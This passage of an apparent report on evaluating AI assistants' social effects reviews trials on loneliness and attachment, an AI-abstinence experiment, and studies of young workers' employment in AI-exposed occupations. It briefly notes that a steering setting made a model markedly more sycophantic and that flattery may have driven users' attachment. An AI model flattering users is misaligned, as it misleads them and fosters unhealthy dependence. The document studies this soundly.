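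*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the economists' plan for the trial, left open whether the conversations would help people work through their problems or encourage them to brood. The people assigned to talk to an AI ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. They still rated the conversations as pleasant, so a user satisfaction survey would have wrongly suggested that the conversations were good for them.

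A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), found no such harm. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

The size of the trials may explain the disagreement. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is roughly

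2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Fréget and colleagues planned for about 4,000 people per group at the end, which gives 0.06. Guingrich and Graziano had 78 and 77, which gives 0.45. Their trial could easily have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one that the French trial could detect. By the same reasoning, a significant result in a trial as large as the French one doesn't mean that the average person became much lonelier.

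Guingrich and Graziano also found a reason to distrust people's own accounts of what a chatbot has done for them. Participants who saw Replika as more human were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends. But seeing it as more human was not significantly associated with their scores on a social health questionnaire.

Some of the harm in the French study may have come from the subject of the conversations rather than from talking to an AI. The treatment group both talked to an AI and spent time every day on their own feelings and worries, which the control group was not asked to do. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, all participants talked to an AI, and those assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

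A control group that wrote about its feelings without an AI would help settle this. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia (UBC) trial with such a group. First-year students texted another student, chatted with a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot did ease negative mood, UBC reports, which fits the short-term benefits that De Freitas and colleagues found.

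### Taking the assistant away

These trials all asked people to have conversations they might not otherwise have had. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. To study ordinary use, they recruited 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 services.

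Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking an assistant for help removes small occasions for contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Participants replacing their friends with a chatbot is probably not the explanation, since more than four in five used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If Zhao and colleagues are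 right, an assistant can increase loneliness without being warm, manipulative or even talkative, and no test of its replies would detect the problem.

The effect is small, though, and the trial has weaknesses. In the 14-day group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this, but their adjustment assumes that the information they recorded explains who dropped out. Participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to become more sociable. The bonus was $80 for completing 14 days and $5.71 for completing one, and the extra money may itself have made it easier to go out. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

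### A year of surveys, and what chat logs leave out

In studies lasting as long as a year, researchers mostly have to observe what people choose to do, because few could keep people away from AI or pay them to chat with it every day for that long. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*

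Repeated surveys can show which change came first. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people who felt emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question, went on to use social chatbots more, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

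The order of events rules out some explanations, but not a common cause. Losing a job, for example, might lead someone to start using a chatbot in the spring and to feel isolated by the summer. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. The French trial makes it more plausible that their result is causal, but it tested one month of assigned conversations, so it can't confirm the effects of a year of voluntary use.

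Chat logs are another way to study voluntary use, and they are more accurate than people's memories. In the follow-up to Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in number of messages or time spent.

Logs don't record what happens in the rest of a user's life. Suppose someone asks an assistant every day how to answer messages from a partner, and then stops. The log can't show whether the relationship improved, whether it ended, or whether the person switched to another assistant. It also can't show whether they sent the suggested replies or came to regret them. Logs are therefore weak evidence of a loss of autonomy. A researcher can count how often users hand over a decision, but can't tell from the logs whether they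 have become less able to decide for themselves or would approve of the arrangement a year later.

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion service. Those who chatted more often and shared more personal information reported lower well-being, according to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a summary of the work. The team was still trying to find out which features of the conversations were behind the correlation, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The correlation may also arise because unhappy people have more to confide.

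### Models change before the results arrive

Developers may replace a model before a long study of it is finished, so a critic could reasonably object that such studies are always about outdated products. Fang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues ran their trials between April and June 2025 with an open model much smaller than the leading ones of the time.

Kirk and colleagues' method provides a partial answer, because they studied a behaviour that many models share to different degrees. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. They scored the steered Llama in the same way, so they could place every model on the λ scale. The median model from 2025 was at 0.28. Scores had been rising by about one point a year, towards 0.5, the setting where attachment peaked. An evaluator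 could score a new model in an afternoon and use the score as a proxy for effects that took a month to observe.

This works only if models with the same score affect people in the same way, which nobody has yet established. The score combines several behaviours, so one model could reach 0.28 by joking and another by claiming to have feelings. It also comes from single replies, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that many human-like behaviours first appear later in a conversation. The steering vector also changed sycophancy as well as warmth, raising the model's score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore have been a response to flattery, and a new model that was equally warm but disagreed more readily might produce less attachment.

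No participant used a model set to 0.28, so any prediction for that setting has to come from a curve fitted to the settings around it. The 6.04-point difference in separation distress is between models at 0.5 and 1 and deliberately cold ones. A typical assistant from 2025 would differ much less from a neutral model.

Zhao and colleagues blocked all the main assistants at once, so their result doesn't depend on any one model. It measures the effect of having access to AI in mid-2026, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment as assistants take over more tasks. The λ scale can't replace those repeats, because an assistant that does more of the things people used to ask each other for could leave them lonelier even if it is no friendlier than before. The scale is more promising for attachment. Researchers could test it by running a shorter trial with a newer model and checking whether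 users become as attached as the model's score predicts.

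## How can effects on society be measured, and who measures them?

Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI for two weeks, but everyone around them, including friends and employers, could still use it. The trial therefore measured how giving up AI affects a person in a society that keeps it. Comparing that society with one without AI would be part of systemic-impact evaluation, the third layer of the framework that Weidinger and colleagues proposed.

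### Looking for effects before they spread

A developer can look for wider effects early by limiting who gets a system. In a staged release, the developer gives it to a few people, checks for problems, and then gives it to more. OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. A pilot is similar but takes place in one setting, such as a hospital or a school district. Both methods can reveal faults while they are still easy to fix, but they are not much use for studying effects that appear only when most people have the system, such as a change in what employers expect from job applicants.

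In an impact assessment, evaluators list the people and things a system might affect, including people who will never use it, and estimate how likely and how serious each effect is. Some effects can be calculated. For example, if an assistant uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity per answer and gives a billion answers a day, it uses 300 megawatt-hours a day. That causes 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a day on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 150 tonnes on a grid that emits 500 grams. Other effects, such as changes in public trust, are much harder to estimate because there is no equivalent figure for how much each answer contributes to them.

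Evaluators can also use forecasts and simulations. A forecaster might rate how much of each occupation's work a language model could do, and a simulation might give thousands of simulated people rules for sharing news and then add false stories. Both methods are cheap and put nobody at risk, but the results depend on assumptions about how people will behave. For example, a rating of how much of an accountant's job AI could do doesn't show whether firms will hire fewer accountants, or more because accounting has become cheaper.

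### Small effects on very large numbers of people

An effect on society can be too small for an ordinary trial to detect. By the formula for trial size given earlier, a trial with 1,000 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations.

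A change of 0.02 standard deviations is negligible for any one person. But suppose loneliness follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and people more than two standard deviations above the average are lonely enough to need help. In a population of a billion, about 22.8 million people are above that threshold. If an assistant raises everyone's loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations, about 1.1 million more people need help, for a total of about 23.9 million.

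Researchers with millions of usage records could easily detect a difference this small, but a larger sample doesn't remove the bias that comes from people choosing how much to use an assistant.

### When everyone has the assistant

Even a very large trial can give the wrong answer if the assistant affects people who don't use it. Imagine 200 people applying for 100 jobs. Researchers give half of the applicants an assistant that improves their applications, and 60 of them get jobs, compared with 40 of the others. The trial would correctly show that the assistant raised a user's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But the extra jobs that users got came entirely from non-users, and there would still be only 100 jobs if all 200 applicants had the assistant.

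One remedy is to randomise whole groups. Researchers can give the assistant to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare total employment between towns, which counts applicants who lose out to their neighbours. This needs many more people, because residents of the same town share employers and schools and so tend to be alike. Statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per town and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would then take about 430 towns in each group instead of 39.

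Randomising towns is also hard once a product is on sale. Companies usually launch assistants across whole countries at once, which soon leaves no one without access to serve as a comparison. In a staggered rollout, the developer would choose by lot which regions, schools or firms get access first. Until the last ones join, researchers could compare those that have the assistant with those still waiting. This is easier to defend than a permanent control group because everyone eventually gets the product. But it can't measure effects that take longer than the delay to appear, and people in a waiting town may already work for firms elsewhere that have the assistant.

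OpenAI did not stagger the release of ChatGPT in this way, so economists studying its effect on jobs instead mostly compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP. The study followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could automate their tasks, and divided them into five groups.

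Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

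Some details make AI a plausible cause. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. It was sharpest in the states that use AI most. Higher interest rates don't explain it well, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. Leaving out technology firms also makes little difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nonetheless call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. In a version of the analysis going back to 2018, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. It is hard to say which figure is better. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, employers might be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI,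 and the smaller figure would be closer to the truth. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Exposed occupations had also diverged from the least exposed ones before ChatGPT, gaining about 13 points on them early in the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points relative to the same group. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, but a return to normal can't explain the other 17.

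The most serious doubt is how well ADP's clients represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. The two sources matched closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain part of that mismatch.

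### France and Canada

In October 2026, the French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. They combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a central bank survey of firms' use of AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. A language model rated each occupation's exposure, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact that its tasks require. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and the gap in hiring was smaller among older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

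| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 |
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 |
| Outcome | Number of people employed | New permanent contracts |
| More exposed occupations | Down 11% | Down 28% |
| Less exposed occupations | Up 10% | Down 7.5% |

The French fall is much larger than the American one, but the two studies measured different things. Young people in France's most exposed occupations also left permanent jobs 23% less often. If an occupation has 100 young workers, and 20 used to join and 20 used to leave each year, a 28% fall in hiring and a 23% fall in departures would mean that about 14.4 join and 15.4 leave. The occupation would then shrink by only about one young worker a year. This helps explain how hiring could fall steeply even though the French study also found that total employment at firms using AI intensively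 did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

The fall in departures also makes it less certain why firms hired fewer people. AI may have been doing some of the work, or fewer staff may have left and needed replacing. Either way, a graduate looking for a first permanent job has fewer openings.

The Bank of Canada has also looked for effects of AI on jobs. Its *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* reports little evidence of a large effect, but some indications that certain people find it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

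### Why the answers differ

These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of them indicates mass job losses, and in both the American and the French data, the change came from employers hiring fewer people, not from more people losing their jobs. An Irish government report also found that the adjustment came mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*. The main disagreement is over how much of the fall in youth hiring is due to AI, which depends heavily on what would have happened without it.

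Using less exposed occupations as the comparison raises the same problem as the 200 job applicants. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP data in November 2022, 57 were in more exposed occupations and 43 were in less exposed ones. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, for a total of 98. If graduates who would once have become programmers or customer service agents took less exposed jobs instead, they lowered the first number and raised the second, so the 19% gap counts them twice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in how often workers moved between exposure groups, but that doesn't rule out people choosing a different occupation from the start.

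More than two jobs in every 100 may be missing, however, because employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11%. Employment among young workers might have been expected to grow too. The 19% figure is a good measure of how far two groups of occupations have diverged, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how many young people are out of work because of AI.

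Exposure also differs from use. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees and found that about two-thirds used generative AI, including firms only experimenting with it. Of the firms using it, 31% had already seen productivity gains. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, which complicates comparisons between firms that use it and firms that don't, even though these seem more direct than comparisons between occupations. Large firms adopt it more often, and a firm that is already growing may have more money to spend on new software.

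The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. More years of data would help with the first problem, but they would help less with showing which changes AI caused, because there will be fewer occupations and firms that AI has barely affected to compare with.

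### Effects that no single user or agent has

Some effects are properties of a group, so evaluators can miss them even after studying every member separately. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were more similar to one another, which a study of individual users would have missed. The experiment used one model and one small task, so it is evidence of how writing could become more uniform, but it does not measure what has happened to published fiction.

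Assistants can also affect each other. Two of them might compete for the same appointment, or follow conflicting instructions from different users. The Google DeepMind paper on advanced assistants calls for evaluations of several agents together, although the three layers in its evaluation chapter don't include one for interactions between AI systems. Such tests could count as capability evaluation because they need no human participants, but they measure how the assistants behave as a group.

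Suppose an assistant checks a restaurant's website every ten seconds for a cancelled booking. One such assistant does no harm, so a developer who tested it alone would find nothing wrong, but ten thousand of them could overload the site.

### Who should do the measuring?

The DeepMind paper's evaluation chapter assigns the three layers of evaluation to different organisations. Model developers have the main responsibility for evaluating capabilities because they know their systems best, though outside auditors with the right skills can do it too. Product developers are best placed to study users. Public bodies are best placed to measure effects on society because they have financial, environmental and other expertise that AI companies lack. The chapter also says that everyone shares some responsibility for all three layers. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but it makes it easy for each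 organisation to assume that another is doing the work.

The employment studies partly support this division. Two central banks and the French Treasury did what the chapter expects of public bodies, and the Banque de France could link official job records to its own survey of firms. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues depended on ADP, a private payroll company that helps fund their university laboratory and can review the paper to keep confidential information out of it. They also needed Anthropic's figures on what people ask its AI model Claude to do, to separate occupations where AI replaces work from those where it assists. So public bodies may have the expertise to study society, but they can't see how people use AI unless companies publish that information or a law requires them to.

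For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 sources published after release. They found that developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they can't find out where training data came from or what working conditions content moderators had unless the developer tells them. In interviews with the researchers, developers described such disclosures as a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

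That review defines "social impact" narrowly, including measures of the model and how developers built it but excluding effects on people and society after release. Its results therefore cover only the first of the three layers in the chapter's division of labour, where developers have the most knowledge and the least justification for not doing the work. The results can't show whether anyone is doing the work at the other two layers.

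*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2025) argues that voluntary effort is not enough. It draws on how transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals developed their safety testing to conclude that tests should reflect performance in real use, that researchers should keep revising the tests, and that the work needs lasting institutions with shared standards. The comparison with medicines is useful but imperfect, because assistants, unlike drugs, change after release.

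Some government work already resembles what they propose. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a programme that combines tests of models, attempts to make them misbehave, and field tests with people using them. The field tests belong to the human-interaction layer. For effects on society, the closest equivalents are the labour-market studies by central banks and treasuries. These bodies study AI as one of many influences on the economy and have no particular authority over the companies that make it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide the most regular measurements, publishing updated employment figures every month for as long as ADP supplies the data.
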